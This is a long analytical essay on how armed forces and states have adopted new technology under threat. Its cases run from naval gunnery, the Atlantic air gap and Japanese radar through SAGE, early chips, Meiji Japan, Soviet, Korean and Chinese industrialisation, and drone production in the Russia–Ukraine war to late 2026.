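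In 1899, five American ships fired for five minutes each at an old lightship 1,600 yards away and hit its sails twice. Six years later, a single gunner using the new method hit a target at the same range 15 times in one minute. Morison estimates that accuracy in the British and American navies rose by about 3,000% over those six years.

William Sims, a junior American officer, learned the method from Scott in China in 1900 and sent Washington 13 reports on it over two years. At first nobody answered. When Sims sent copies to other officers, the Bureau of Ordnance replied that American equipment was as good as British, so any fault must lie with the crews' training, and that continuous aiming was impossible. In its tests, five men could not move a six-inch gun fast enough to offset a roll of five degrees in ten seconds. But the bureau ran those tests on land. At sea, inertia helps the gunner,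 because a heavy barrel tends to keep its direction while the ship rolls beneath it. Officials then called Sims an egotist and a falsifier of evidence.

Sims finally wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home in late 1902 and made him inspector of target practice.

Morison gives several reasons for the resistance. Sims was a lieutenant 8,000 miles away, criticising equipment that the bureau's own staff had designed. The navy had just beaten Spain with the old method, although only 121 of its 9,500 shots had hit. Officers also sensed, correctly, that better gunnery would upset the way the service was organised. Gunnery officers, who had counted for little, became some of the most important people on a ship and were promoted faster. Sims made agreement harder by being so insulting that his opponents could not give way without looking weak.

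But the United States was at peace, and its navy was in no danger. The episode shows how a service can resist a proven improvement, but not whether it would still do so under a serious threat.

### The gap in the middle of the Atlantic

Britain depended on convoys from North America, and German submarines, or U-boats, hunted them in groups. U-boats could keep up with a convoy only on the surface, so an aircraft could spoil an attack just by forcing them to dive. Almost no land-based aircraft could reach an area of the mid-Atlantic about 300 miles wide and 600 miles long. *Britain and the Delay in Closing the Mid-Atlantic "Air Gap"* (Goette, 2005) reports that British officials recognised the problem by late 1941 but did not solve it until spring 1943.

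They already had a suitable aircraft. In September 1941, the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command began flying nine American Liberator bombers with extra fuel tanks, which could patrol 700 to 1,000 miles from base. But Bomber Command wanted long-range aircraft for attacks on Germany, and for most of 1942 the navy and Coastal Command lost the argument:

| 1942 | Request | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| February | Nine squadrons of American heavy bombers | The Air Staff wants to keep its bombers together and their crews trained for bombing |
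| March | Further appeals for Liberators | The air minister, Archibald Sinclair, says targets at sea are "uncertain, fleeting and difficult to hit". The head of the air force, Charles Portal, fears the Americans will send fewer bombers if Britain flies them over the sea |
| April | A share of new Liberators | A cabinet committee gives Coastal Command 8 out of 22 |
| May | The loan of two bomber squadrons | Arthur Harris of Bomber Command objects. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, says he "cannot further deplete Bomber Command" |
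| June | Priority for protecting ships | Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, says Coastal Command should fly its existing aircraft more often |

Coastal Command then made its own mistake. It received 32 more Liberators between July and September, but used them to hunt U-boats in the Bay of Biscay, off France, instead of extending their range to cover the gap. Its leaders, too, preferred attacking submarines to guarding ships.

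In early September, a single long-range Liberator forced at least eight U-boats near a convoy to dive. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, wrote in his war diary that he was "gravely concerned" that such air cover would spread across the Atlantic. On 24 October, Churchill called the U-boats the greatest danger to Britain but still put bombing first. Then he saw the shipping losses for October, 94 ships and about 619,000 tons. By 18 November, a new committee under Churchill had put protecting shipping ahead of bombing and ordered 33 of Coastal Command's own Liberators to be converted.

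The committee expected a Scottish company to convert three Liberators a week. But the company was busy with other work, and the American factory had built the tail turrets badly, so only two were flying by early February. U-boats sank 119 ships in November and 97 in the first twenty days of March. At the end of March, Coastal Command had 34 long-range Liberators, of which 20 were fit to fly.

In May 1943 about forty Liberators were covering the mid-Atlantic gap, almost exactly the number that Coastal Command's chief had requested the previous November. The Allies sank 41 U-boats that month, and Dönitz withdrew the rest from the mid-Atlantic convoy routes. New escort groups, small aircraft carriers and codebreaking also contributed.

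For about a year, then, the delay was largely a choice. For the next six months it was mostly due to incapacity, because the conversions ran behind plan despite an order from the prime minister. Goette blames Churchill above all, and Benbow (2014), in *The Admiralty, the Air Ministry and the Battle of the Atlantic, 1940-43*, also considers the misallocation of aircraft avoidable. The historian Christopher Bell is less critical of Churchill, who backed the eventual solution at once and deserves some of the credit for it. That solution was easier to accept because it took no aircraft from the bombing of Germany.

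The air force was so committed to one use of the heavy bomber that it would spare hardly any for another, though it was not hostile to new technology.

### Japanese radar

Japan had some of the knowledge needed for radar early. Hidetsugu Yagi and his assistant invented an antenna that British and American radar later used, but people in Japan did not understand its value when he patented it in 1926, according to the Japan Patent Office's *Hidetsugu Yagi*. The Japanese forces learned how useful it was for radar only in 1942, from British equipment they had captured in Singapore.

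The Japanese navy experimented with radar before the war and detected ships in Tokyo Bay at up to 5 kilometres. *A Short Survey of Japanese Radar* (1945), by the US Far East Air Forces, dates this to 1937 and says the navy gave up because it considered the range unsatisfactory. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, dates it to 1939 and gives more of the navy's reasons. Its leaders feared that a ship using radar would reveal its position, and they regarded radar as mainly defensive. The navy also had perhaps the best optical instruments in the world and crews trained to fight at night.

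The Japanese navy changed its mind about radar because of a battle between the British and the Italians. In March 1941, off Cape Matapan in Greece, British ships with radar surprised an Italian squadron at night and destroyed two heavy cruisers and two destroyers. The Japanese did not know that British codebreakers had given warning of the Italian fleet, so they attributed the victory entirely to radar. On 2 August the navy ministry ordered a crash programme. By that autumn, the navy was making magnetrons for microwave radar and was only a few months behind the Americans in this field, as the Far East Air Forces' investigators were surprised to discover.

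But Japan still had no radar on its warships when it attacked Pearl Harbor that December, and none of its ships at Midway had it in June 1942. Lookouts there spotted the American dive bombers only when they were almost overhead, and Japan lost four aircraft carriers. Radar alone might not have saved them. Each American carrier had a room where officers combined reports and directed the fighters. The Japanese had no such system, and their fighters had poor radios.

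In October 1942, off Cape Esperance in the Solomon Islands, American ships with radar surprised a Japanese force at night and sank a cruiser and a destroyer. The following spring, the Japanese navy decided to put radar on every type of warship where possible. The sets could be effective. That July, a Japanese destroyer used radar to find an American force first, and its group sank an American destroyer with torpedoes fired from so far away that the American commander blamed a submarine.

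By then the navy wanted radar but could not catch up. By one estimate, Japan had only 5 to 10% of the researchers that the Americans thought a full radar programme needed, and the army and navy split them between separate programmes. Manufacturers had to keep a separate team for each service. Civilian scientists could not board warships to see how their equipment worked. In August 1943 the services set up a joint committee, but it could not get them to agree on one system for identifying friendly aircraft, so the army could not tell the navy's planes from the enemy's. At the end of the war, Japanese radar was about as advanced as American radar had been in 1942.

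### What makes a service change?

Barry Posen argues that armed forces rarely change on their own. When an outside threat grows, he says, worried civilian leaders overrule the generals, often with help from an unconventional officer. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* describes this as change from the top down.

Roosevelt and Sims fit the roles of the civilian and the unconventional officer exactly, but there was no serious threat. In the Atlantic the threat was enormous, yet for most of 1942 Churchill, the most powerful civilian in Britain, sided with the officers who were delaying the change. In Japan no civilian could overrule the navy, which changed its approach on its own after studying battles. Danger mattered in both wartime cases, but leaders acted on it only when particular losses made it impossible to ignore.

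Stephen Rosen thinks people exaggerate the role of civilians. According to Small Wars Journal's summary of his account, major change happens when senior officers redefine how their service will fight and open promotion to younger officers who follow the new approach. Sims did have help inside the navy. According to War on the Rocks, the admiral commanding the Asiatic Fleet made sure that Sims's papers reached Washington. But gunnery officers' prospects improved only after Roosevelt intervened, so promotion better explains why the reform lasted than why it began.

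Careers also influenced the British dispute. Harris had commanded a flying-boat squadron in the 1920s and thought it a waste of time. But new career paths take years to create, so they could not have closed the air gap in time. Rosen's work on wartime change is more useful here because it focuses on how leaders measure success. In early 1943 the physicist Patrick Blackett calculated how many ships an aircraft saved by staying near a convoy, and showed that convoys were also the best place to find and sink U-boats. This convinced Portal, who agreed to convert all ninety Liberators the air force was about to receive.

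Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, asks instead how much money and how much organisational change an innovation demands. Money includes the price of each item and whether armed forces can use commercial technology. Organisational change is greatest when an innovation disrupts what a service sees as its main task, or lowers the status of its leading group, such as fighter pilots in an air force. His measures fit the three cases fairly well:

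| Case | Money needed | Organisational change needed | What overcame the resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous aiming | Little | New training at first, then new tactics and ship designs | An order from the president |
| Long-range Liberators | Little, for about forty aircraft | Putting convoys ahead of bombing | Shipping losses, then Blackett's figures |
| Japanese radar | A great deal for Japan's small electronics industry | New ways to fight at night and direct fighters, and cooperation between the services | Foreign and Japanese defeats |

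Horowitz's approach explains why cheap improvements can meet fierce resistance. It explains timing less well, since forty Liberators cost about the same in March 1942, when the Air Staff refused them, as in November, when Churchill's committee approved them.

### Which uses of AI demand the most change?

Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine because armed forces can build it into many tools. The demands of adopting it therefore depend on how they use it.

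AI assistants that draft memos or summarise reports are commercial software and cost little per user. The people who use them keep their jobs, ranks and commanders. Project Maven, an American military programme, set out to identify objects in drone video automatically. Analysts have more to learn with this kind of software, because they must judge when to trust it, but their place in the organisation can stay much the same.

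An AI system might recommend within seconds which unit should fire at which target. To benefit from that speed, an army has to decide who may overrule the system and who answers for its mistakes. It also has to retrain or remove the staff officers who used to prepare such decisions, and rehearse the new arrangement in large exercises. If swarms of cheap drones make large ships and crewed aircraft look like poor value, officers who built their careers on those ships and aircraft have a reason to oppose the drones.

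On these measures, office tools should spread through an army years before new methods of command do, even if both use the same AI model. The number of soldiers who use a chatbot is therefore poor evidence of how much an army has changed the way it fights. Procurement rules can slow the spread of either the tools or the methods.

Horowitz himself cites the aircraft carrier as a warning. The British navy invented it in 1918 but, as the world's leader in battleships, saw its planes mainly as spotters for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and changed naval warfare.

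Horowitz was writing in 2018 about AI that performs narrow tasks. The AI Futures Project's argument that general-purpose AI needs fewer supporting changes could apply to headquarters too. An AI agent that does a staff officer's whole job might fit into the organisation more easily than a specialised system. But it would also threaten that officer's position more directly, so officers might resist it more strongly.

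### When resistance is reasonable

People who resist a new technology are sometimes right. SLDinfo's *The "Lead User" Approach to Transformation*, a commentary on military change, describes bureaucratic caution as useful in stable times but disastrous when an organisation has to change. Many new weapons fail, which endangers the crews who rely on them. The US Navy, for example, should have been more sceptical of the Mark 14 torpedo's new magnetic trigger.

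Sceptics in 1942 had some evidence for their view. Until October, Coastal Command could not set its depth charges to explode shallow enough to destroy a U-boat that was on the surface or just diving. The Liberators' attacks that summer protected convoys but sank nothing, so they looked ineffective to anyone who counted only sunken submarines. In several night battles early in the Pacific war, Japanese lookouts saw American ships before American radar operators identified the Japanese ships.

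Doubt was less reasonable when the doubters avoided a fair test or demanded stronger evidence for one option than for another. The Bureau of Ordnance could have tried Sims's method on a ship. The Japanese navy was sensible not to equip its fleet with a radar that reached only 5 kilometres, but it could have continued the research at little cost. British air leaders demanded proof that aircraft were useful over the sea while accepting much weaker evidence for bombing. A post-war British survey estimated that bombing reduced German war production in 1942 by only 0.5%.

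Those who expect rivalry to overcome resistance also reply that defeat eventually removes forces that refuse to change. Japan lost the war, and the Allies abolished its navy. But radar was only one of many American advantages, and the war went on for three years after Midway. Defeat also selects more weakly than competition between companies does. A steel buyer can switch to a new supplier, but a country normally has one navy and rarely fights a war that could destroy it. Without Roosevelt, Sims's opponents might have kept the old way of aiming until an enemy exposed its weakness.

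A military service can learn from other countries' defeats before it suffers its own. The Japanese navy did so after Matapan, eight months before Pearl Harbor, but it had too few engineers to act on the lesson in time.

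## What can a threatened state speed up without open war?

On 3 September 1949, an American weather plane landed in Alaska with radioactive dust collected off the Soviet coast. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb about three years earlier than American intelligence had expected. The United States was at peace and, unlike Japan in 1942, had plenty of engineers. It spent the next fourteen years building SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a network of computers that guided fighters towards enemy bombers. Poorer countries that feared stronger ones had to acquire whole industries first, and some of their attempts were disastrous.

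### The air-defence computer

Until then, American air defence had received whatever money the other forces left, according to ADC's *The Birth of SAGE*, an official air force history. Soon after the Soviet test, George Valley, a physicist at MIT, visited a radar station and found wartime equipment and poorly trained operators. From January 1950 he led a committee that met weekly to look for something better.

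Radar cannot detect aircraft below the horizon, so a low-flying bomber could fly undetected between widely spaced stations. Placing many radars close together would fill the gaps, but a computer would have to combine their reports as they arrived. MIT Lincoln Laboratory recounts that when Valley telephoned computer manufacturers with this idea, they dismissed him as a crackpot.

A suitable machine, Whirlwind, was half built on Valley's campus. It had begun in 1944 as part of a flight simulator for the navy, and its expected cost had grown from $875,000 to almost $3 million. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that the navy planned to cut Whirlwind's yearly budget from $1.15 million to $250,000. The need for air defence saved the project. In September 1950 a radar followed an aircraft and sent the data down a telephone line to Whirlwind, which showed the result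 on its screen.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests an atomic bomb |
| September 1950 | Whirlwind receives live radar data |
| October 1952 | IBM gets its first contract to turn Whirlwind into a production machine |
| 1956 | IBM unveils the prototype |
| August 1957 | The Soviet Union tests an intercontinental missile |
| 1958 | The first SAGE centre begins operating, in New Jersey |
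| 1963 | SAGE is complete |
| 1984 | The air force retires it |

The scientists who studied the plan in 1951 recommended a $2 billion system, according to Douglas Noble. IBM puts SAGE's final cost at around $8 billion, and the Computer History Museum's *How Big Was SAGE?* puts it at more than $10 billion. IBM's 56 computers cost $30 million each, or about $1.7 billion in all. Most of the money went on other things the system needed, including radars, buildings, 25,000 telephone lines and a program of about a million instructions, at a time when hardly anyone had written a large program.

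A threatened state can speed up a project for years and still finish after its rival has changed weapons. By the time the first SAGE centre opened, the Soviet Union had already tested a missile that SAGE could not track or stop. The Chicago Boyz blog post *The Baroque Computers of the Apocalypse* counters that new missiles take years to deploy and that bombers still mattered in the Cuban crisis of 1962. That is fair, but a few missiles could have destroyed the SAGE centres before the bombers arrived. Since the Soviet Union never attacked, nobody found out how well the system worked.

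SAGE did more for IBM. It brought in 80% of the company's computing revenue between 1952 and 1955, and at its peak about 7,000 IBM employees worked on it. They gained experience with faster memory and with computers that respond at once to people at distant terminals, which IBM used to build Sabre, a reservation system for American Airlines. Sabre handled all the airline's bookings by 1964, but travel agents didn't get Sabre terminals until 1976.

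### Threats that were smaller than they looked

American intelligence had underestimated the Soviet Union in 1949, but it mostly overestimated it for the next twelve years. At a parade near Moscow in July 1955, the Soviet air force reportedly flew the same new bombers past the spectators twice. Some forecasts then gave it as many as 800 long-range bombers by 1960, when it actually had fewer than 200. Photographs from U-2 spy planes began to show in 1956 that this "bomber gap" did not exist, but they were secret, and that year Congress added about $900 million to the U.S. Air Force's budget.

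Fear of a "missile gap" followed the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. American estimates allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 election. In September 1961, using pictures from the first spy satellites, American intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and even that was too high. Kennedy's government still approved a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles afterward.

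Decision-makers therefore adopt AI in response to the threat they believe they face. The Italian firms in Cullen and colleagues' survey mostly underestimated how many of their competitors used robots or AI. Armed forces are more likely to overestimate their rivals, because rivals hide their weaknesses and an official who underestimates an enemy risks a catastrophe. Overestimating a threat can speed adoption as effectively as a real threat, but it also directs money towards the wrong problem.

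### Buying chips before anyone else wanted them

An integrated circuit, or chip, puts several transistors and their connections on one piece of material. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild soon found a practical way to manufacture chips. The first chips were slow and cost many times as much as the separate parts they replaced. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, they were worth the price mainly in aircraft, missiles and spacecraft, where small size and low power use mattered most.

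In 1962 NASA chose chips for the computer that would guide its Apollo spacecraft to the moon, and the air force chose them for the Minuteman II missile. The sales figures below come from *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), which drew on the economist John Tilton. The average prices are also Tilton's.

| Year | Chip sales, $ million | Government's share | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 |
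| 1963 | 16 | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | 41 | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | 79 | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | 148 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | 228 | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | 312 | 37% | $2.33 |

Dividing sales by price gives about 80,000 chips in 1962 and a total of roughly 240 million by the end of 1968. The total doubled between eleven and twelve times while the price fell by 95%, or about 23% for each doubling. This fits Tilton's finding that costs fell by 20 to 30% with each doubling of output, cited in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery 2011). Manufacturers learned by making chips, and the government paid for nearly nine tenths of that production up to 1964.

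The armed forces were much less successful at choosing what to invent. In the 1950s the army, navy and air force each paid for a different way of shrinking electronics, and none of the three was the integrated circuit. Kilby worked without government money, although his employer had military customers in mind. Noyce, in *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, estimated that $2 million of government spending had prompted about $100 million of research, mostly from companies. The promise of large orders worked like a prize for whoever met the military's needs.

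The orders required each supplier to find a second company that could make an identical chip, so that trouble at one factory would not delay a missile. This spread the knowledge, because the supplier had to give a potential competitor its designs and enough of its methods to make the chip.

Civilian companies took longer to adopt chips. IBM, the largest private buyer of electronic components, decided not to use them in its System/360 computers. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*, the start-up Scientific Data Systems shipped the first commercial computer with chips in 1964, and IBM followed in 1969. Consumer products used 1% of American chips in 1965 and 15% in 1978. In 1984 only about 8% of American households had a computer. Rivalry with the Soviet Union probably made chips cheap years earlier than civilian demand would have, but it could not supply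 the software and skills that households and offices needed before chips were useful to them.

The armed forces did not remain quick adopters. By the late 1970s their chips had fallen behind civilian ones, and in 1979 the Defense Department began a programme to produce much faster chips. Its cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. The first chips met their performance targets, and the services found many possible uses for them, but Slomovic reports that by 1988 only one system, the F-111D jet, was receiving them. Managers of weapons programmes did not want to risk using untried and expensive parts. Intel had refused to take part, partly because secrecy rules might keep it from selling the results to civilians.

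The Soviet threat had not gone away, so the government's shrinking share of the chip market explains the contrast better. In 1962 the government was the whole market and could make companies design for it. By 1978 it bought a tenth of the chips. Armed forces are also a small part of the market for AI models, and how quickly they adopt AI depends more on their willingness to use what companies sell.

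### Japan's dictionaries

Japan had kept out most foreigners for over two centuries when American warships arrived in 1853. Its rulers knew that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War a decade earlier. They quickly set up an Institute of Barbarian Books to learn what the foreigners knew. The Meiji government, which took power in 1868, made acquiring this knowledge a central aim.

The first obstacle was that Japanese had no words for a steam engine or a telegraph, according to *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025). Americans demonstrated a working locomotive and telegraph in Japan in 1854, but this produced hardly any new vocabulary. Government translators made words from familiar Chinese characters, such as *denshin*, "electric message", for the telegraph. Dictionaries published in 1862 and 1871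 standardized these terms.

Translators could now work directly from English. The number of Western technical books translated into Japanese rose from eight before 1860 to 608 by 1900. Three quarters of the technical translators active between 1870 and 1885 worked for the government. A private publisher had little reason to pay for a translation that a competitor could paraphrase.

Without dictionaries, the work could be slow. One lord's adviser wanted to build a cotton mill, but the book he needed was in English, which he could not read. Translating it into Dutch, which he could read, took a year. The mill opened only in 1867, eleven years after the lord had hired him.

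In 1883, a quarter-century after Japan opened to trade, 80% of its exports were still raw materials and other primary products. By 1896 the share of manufactured goods had tripled to about 60%. Japan also gained banks and railways in these decades, and its silver currency lost value, which made its exports cheaper. To separate the effect of books from these other causes, Juhász and colleagues measured how closely the wording of each industry's technical manuals matched the wording of British patents. Textile manuals resembled the patents closely and charcoal manuals did not, so textile makers had more to gain than charcoal makers from reading about British technology.

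Juhász and colleagues found that the industries with the most to learn grew fastest, but only once people could read about them, as one would expect if books mattered. For each standard deviation of extra resemblance, a Japanese industry's exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster between 1880 and 1910. The pattern appeared only from about 1890. Outside Japan, it appeared in places that spoke English, French, German or Italian, the languages of 84% of all technical books in 1870, but on average not in other places. A general improvement in Japan's economy would not easily explain these results.

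Fear made Japan's rulers willing to learn almost at once, but manufacturing didn't surge until thirty years after the warships came. The country had to build schools and a tax system as well as translate books. Danger gives a government a reason to act, but it doesn't ensure that the government will. China had been in even greater danger than Japan, having itself lost the Opium War, yet Chinese readers still had very few technical books in 1870. In 1910 China's modern cotton mills produced only two thirds to four fifths as much per unit of capital as British mills, while Japan's nearly matched the British.

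Japanese farmers paid for much of this through a land tax. The government wanted to catch up quickly, but when the burden became too heavy and farmers revolted in 1876, it cut the rate from 3% of the land's value to 2.5%.

### The Soviet five-year plans

In February 1931, Joseph Stalin told factory managers that the Soviet Union was fifty to a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or be crushed. The first five-year plan, begun in 1928, was already putting large sums into heavy industry. The Soviet Union also copied American factory designs. Albert Kahn's Detroit firm, which had designed factories for Ford, designed a huge tractor plant at Stalingrad, and the new steelworks at Magnitogorsk was modeled on the one in Gary, Indiana.

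The Soviet state could build steel plants quickly from imported designs, but it had to wait for people to learn to run them. Steel output rose from 4.3 million tonnes in 1928 to 5.9 million in 1932, when the plan had called for about 10 million. It reached 17.7 million in 1937, after peasants had had several years to become steelworkers.

Economists disagree about whether the effort was worthwhile. Robert Allen (2003), in *Farm to Factory*, argues that it was. The Soviet Union had more farm workers than it needed, so moving them into factories and using much of the new steel to make more machines raised output quickly. Allen estimates that average consumption was about a fifth higher in the late 1930s than in 1928. Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2013), in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?*, compare the results with a continuation of the trends of 1885–1913. They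 find that Stalin's policies left people worse off by the equivalent of 24% of their consumption between 1928 and 1940, and better off by 16% after that. Not counting the terror, someone born in 1928 was about 1% worse off overall.

Much of the dispute is about whether tsarist Russia's growth would have lasted. Allen thinks it would have run out because it depended on high wheat prices and railway building, which makes Stalin's record look better by comparison. Cheremukhin and colleagues project that growth forwards. The strongest argument for having industrialised so quickly is that the Soviet Union needed its new steelworks to beat Germany, and neither calculation settles whether it did.

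That argument does not justify how Stalin treated the countryside. From 1929 the state forced peasants onto collective farms and took their grain to feed the cities and pay for imported machines. More than five million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Allen's own simulations suggest that collectivisation, the deadliest part of the programme, added little to industrial growth. When the census of January 1937 found millions fewer people than Stalin had announced, he suppressed the results and had leading statisticians arrested.

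### South Korea after 1973

North Korean commandos attacked the presidential palace in Seoul in 1968, and in 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 of its roughly 60,000 troops there. President Park Chung-hee concluded that South Korea had to be able to make its own weapons. In January 1973 he announced a drive to build up six industries, including steel, shipbuilding and electronics, mostly through cheap loans.

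In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, Nathan Lane (2025) compared these industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing before, during and after the drive. The industries Park favoured grew faster once the drive began and kept their lead after it ended in 1979. Industries that bought their products also gained. Because the drive began in response to American troop withdrawals and ended with Park's assassination, its timing had little to do with how well particular industries were already doing.

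Lane's comparison cannot show whether the whole economy would have done worse if the banks had lent more to textile makers. The drive also did clear harm. By 1979 some machinery factories were largely idle, inflation was high, and Park had used the threat from North Korea to justify a dictatorship that suppressed unions.

Korean companies copied foreign technology, as the Soviet Union had. Japanese engineers helped to build Korea's first large steelworks, and Hyundai began with tanker designs from a Scottish shipyard. But Korean companies also had to export, and a foreign shipping company would refuse a bad tanker whatever the builder had reported to Seoul. Korea also started with a literate workforce and a decade of experience exporting simpler goods. Juhász and colleagues add that Korean policymakers who had studied in Japan adopted similar policies for translating technical knowledge.

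### China's Great Leap Forward

In November 1957 Mao Zedong declared that China would overtake Britain in steel within fifteen years. Soviet engineers were already building about 150 large plants in China, but the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, was meant to industrialise the country much faster. Mao doubled the year's steel target, and tens of millions of people left the fields to melt scrap and ore in small furnaces. China reported 11 million tonnes of steel, about 3 million of which were useless. The furnace campaign did not copy a method that had worked elsewhere, and its workers lacked the skills and materials to make good steel.

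The false figures for grain did far more harm. Local officials competed to announce record harvests, since they could lose their jobs or worse for reporting a low figure. China claimed 375 million tonnes of grain for 1958, when the real harvest was about 200 million. The state then used the claimed harvests to decide how much grain to take. Suppose a commune harvests 200 tonnes and reports 400. If the state takes 30% of the reported harvest, it takes 120 tonnes, and the villagers keep 80 instead of the 140 they would have kept if the commune had reported honestly.

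In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, told Mao privately that the figures were inflated. Mao dismissed him and renewed the campaign. Officials learned that they could be punished for honesty. That year the harvest fell to 170 million tonnes, while the state took more grain than it had in 1957 and exported over 4 million tonnes. Most estimates of deaths from the famine lie between 15 and 45 million, and the worst year was 1960.

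Urgency made this worse by raising the targets beyond anything officials could meet and by making doubt look like disloyalty. The people who set the targets did not go hungry, so they could ignore the results for longer than Japanese ministers facing a tax revolt. Managers in a company or an army also have a reason to exaggerate when they are judged by how much AI they report using, though far less is at stake.

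The same government succeeded in building an atomic bomb, a project whose results nobody could exaggerate. The Soviet Union stopped helping China with the bomb in 1959 and withdrew its engineers the next year. Chinese scientists continued through the famine, with priority for money and materials, and exploded a bomb in October 1964.

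## How fast have Ukraine and Russia adopted drones and autonomy?

In early December 2026, almost five years after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine was preparing for peace talks. American, European and Ukrainian officials had just met to agree on a common position (Fenbert, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*, 2026). Ukraine was ready to stop fighting along the existing front. According to *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026), the main obstacles were Russia's territorial demands and its opposition to European security forces.

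The front was hardly moving, but the air war was getting worse. Jomini of the West (*The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, 2026) counted Russia's sixth net loss of ground in a row in the last week of November, and it was the smallest of the six. Navot (*The Front Is Frozen, the War Is Burning*, 2026) describes a night that month when Russia fired 36 ballistic missiles and Ukraine shot down only four.

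Cheap drones are a large part of why the front is so static. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft with a camera and an explosive charge. A pilot wearing video goggles flies it into a target. Yehor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, says Russian infantry used to attack in groups of 30 to 50. They now come in groups of two to four, because a drone can catch almost anybody who moves.

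### How many drones?

| Year | Ukraine | Russia | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No reliable total | No reliable total | Volunteers try FPV drones, and Russia starts launching Iranian-designed Shaheds at cities |
| 2023 | No reliable total | 140,000 delivered | FPV drones spread as Ukraine runs short of shells |
| 2024 | 1 million ordered by September | 1.5 million made | Russia introduces drones on fibre-optic cable |
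| 2025 | Factories able to make 8 million | About 4 million FPVs | Ukraine uses small drones to shoot down Shaheds |
| 2026 | 8 to 10 million | Over 7 million FPVs planned | Russia turns to jet-powered drones |

Nearly all these numbers come from governments that want to impress an enemy or a donor, and they measure different things. Vladimir Putin gave the Russian figures for 2023 and 2024, which were reported in *Russia aims to increase drone production tenfold in 2024, Putin claims* (Denisova, 2024) and by The Moscow Times (2025). He called the 1.5 million "insufficient".

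The Russian figures for 2025 and 2026 are Ukrainian estimates from RBC-Ukraine's *8–9 million FPV drones made in Ukraine this year* (2026), and they may be too high. In mid-2025 a Ukrainian intelligence official expected Russia to aim for only 2 million FPVs that year, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia aims to produce 2 million FPV drones in 2025*. In June 2026 Denis Manturov, Russia's first deputy prime minister, said that Russian companies could supply over 15,000 a day, about as many as they had made in a month in 2023, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. That is about 5.5 million a year, less than Ukraine's estimate.

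Ukraine's figure for 2024 counts orders, while its figure for 2025 counts what the factories could have made. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that about 40% of the defence industry's total capacity had no funding (Charter 97, *Ukraine Can Produce 8 Million Drones A Year*). In July 2026 he said that Ukraine now made 10 million drones a year (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). A month earlier, 10 million had been a forecast for the whole of 2026 (Kostenko, 2026, *This Year Ukraine Will Make About 10 Million Drones*). Firsov's lower estimate of 8 to 9 million covers only FPVs.

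Purchases confirm that Ukraine's drone supply is growing, but not the exact total. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that by October the ministry's procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. Although the headline refers to production, this figure counts only deliveries to the agency, and brigades and charities also buy drones.

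Long-range drones, which fly hundreds of kilometres to hit cities, refineries and airfields, are far fewer. Ukraine made about 300 a day in August 2026 and wanted to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). In January, Ukraine's top commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi, put Russian output of Shahed-type drones at 404 a day, which would be about 147,000 a year (Free Malaysia Today, *Ukraine's top commander says Russia plans big boost in drone production*, 2026). Ukrainian intelligence put Russia's order for 2026 at a little over 100,000, according to Katola's *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026). One count may include unarmed decoys that the other leaves out.

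### How much of the damage do drones do?

In January 2026, Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council attributed 60% of the Russian army's losses to FPV drones (*Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025*, 2026). Three days later, Zelensky said that drones of all kinds destroyed more than 80% of enemy targets (Office of the President of Ukraine, 2026). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had earlier attributed over two thirds of Russian equipment losses to drones (Ukrinform, *Zelensky: Ukraine has capacity to produce $35B worth of drones*). The three figures have different denominators, so they don't show a rising trend.

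All three estimates come from Ukraine or its backers. Counts based on video also probably give drones too much credit, because drones film their own hits, while the damage from a shell may go unseen. But in February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, reached a similar estimate, that small drones caused 60 to 70% of the damage to Russian equipment. Even half would be a remarkable share for a weapon that hardly existed in either army three years earlier.

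### Measure and countermeasure

An ordinary FPV drone needs two radio links, one for the pilot's commands and one for the drone's video. A jammer drowns them out with noise. Hills and buildings can also cut the links when the drone drops towards its target, so pilots often lose control in the last few hundred metres.

| Measure | First use in combat | Wide use | The other side's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
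| FPV drones | Mid-2022 | Late 2023 | Small jammers on vehicles and in trenches, common by early 2024 |
| Fibre-optic control | Spring 2024 | Early 2025 | Nets over roads and attacks on drone crews, during 2025 |
| Interceptor drones | 2024 | Second half of 2025 | Jet-powered drones, in large numbers from June 2026 |
| Software that steers the last stretch | 2023 | Only partial by late 2025 | Smoke, decoys and camouflage, which armies already had |

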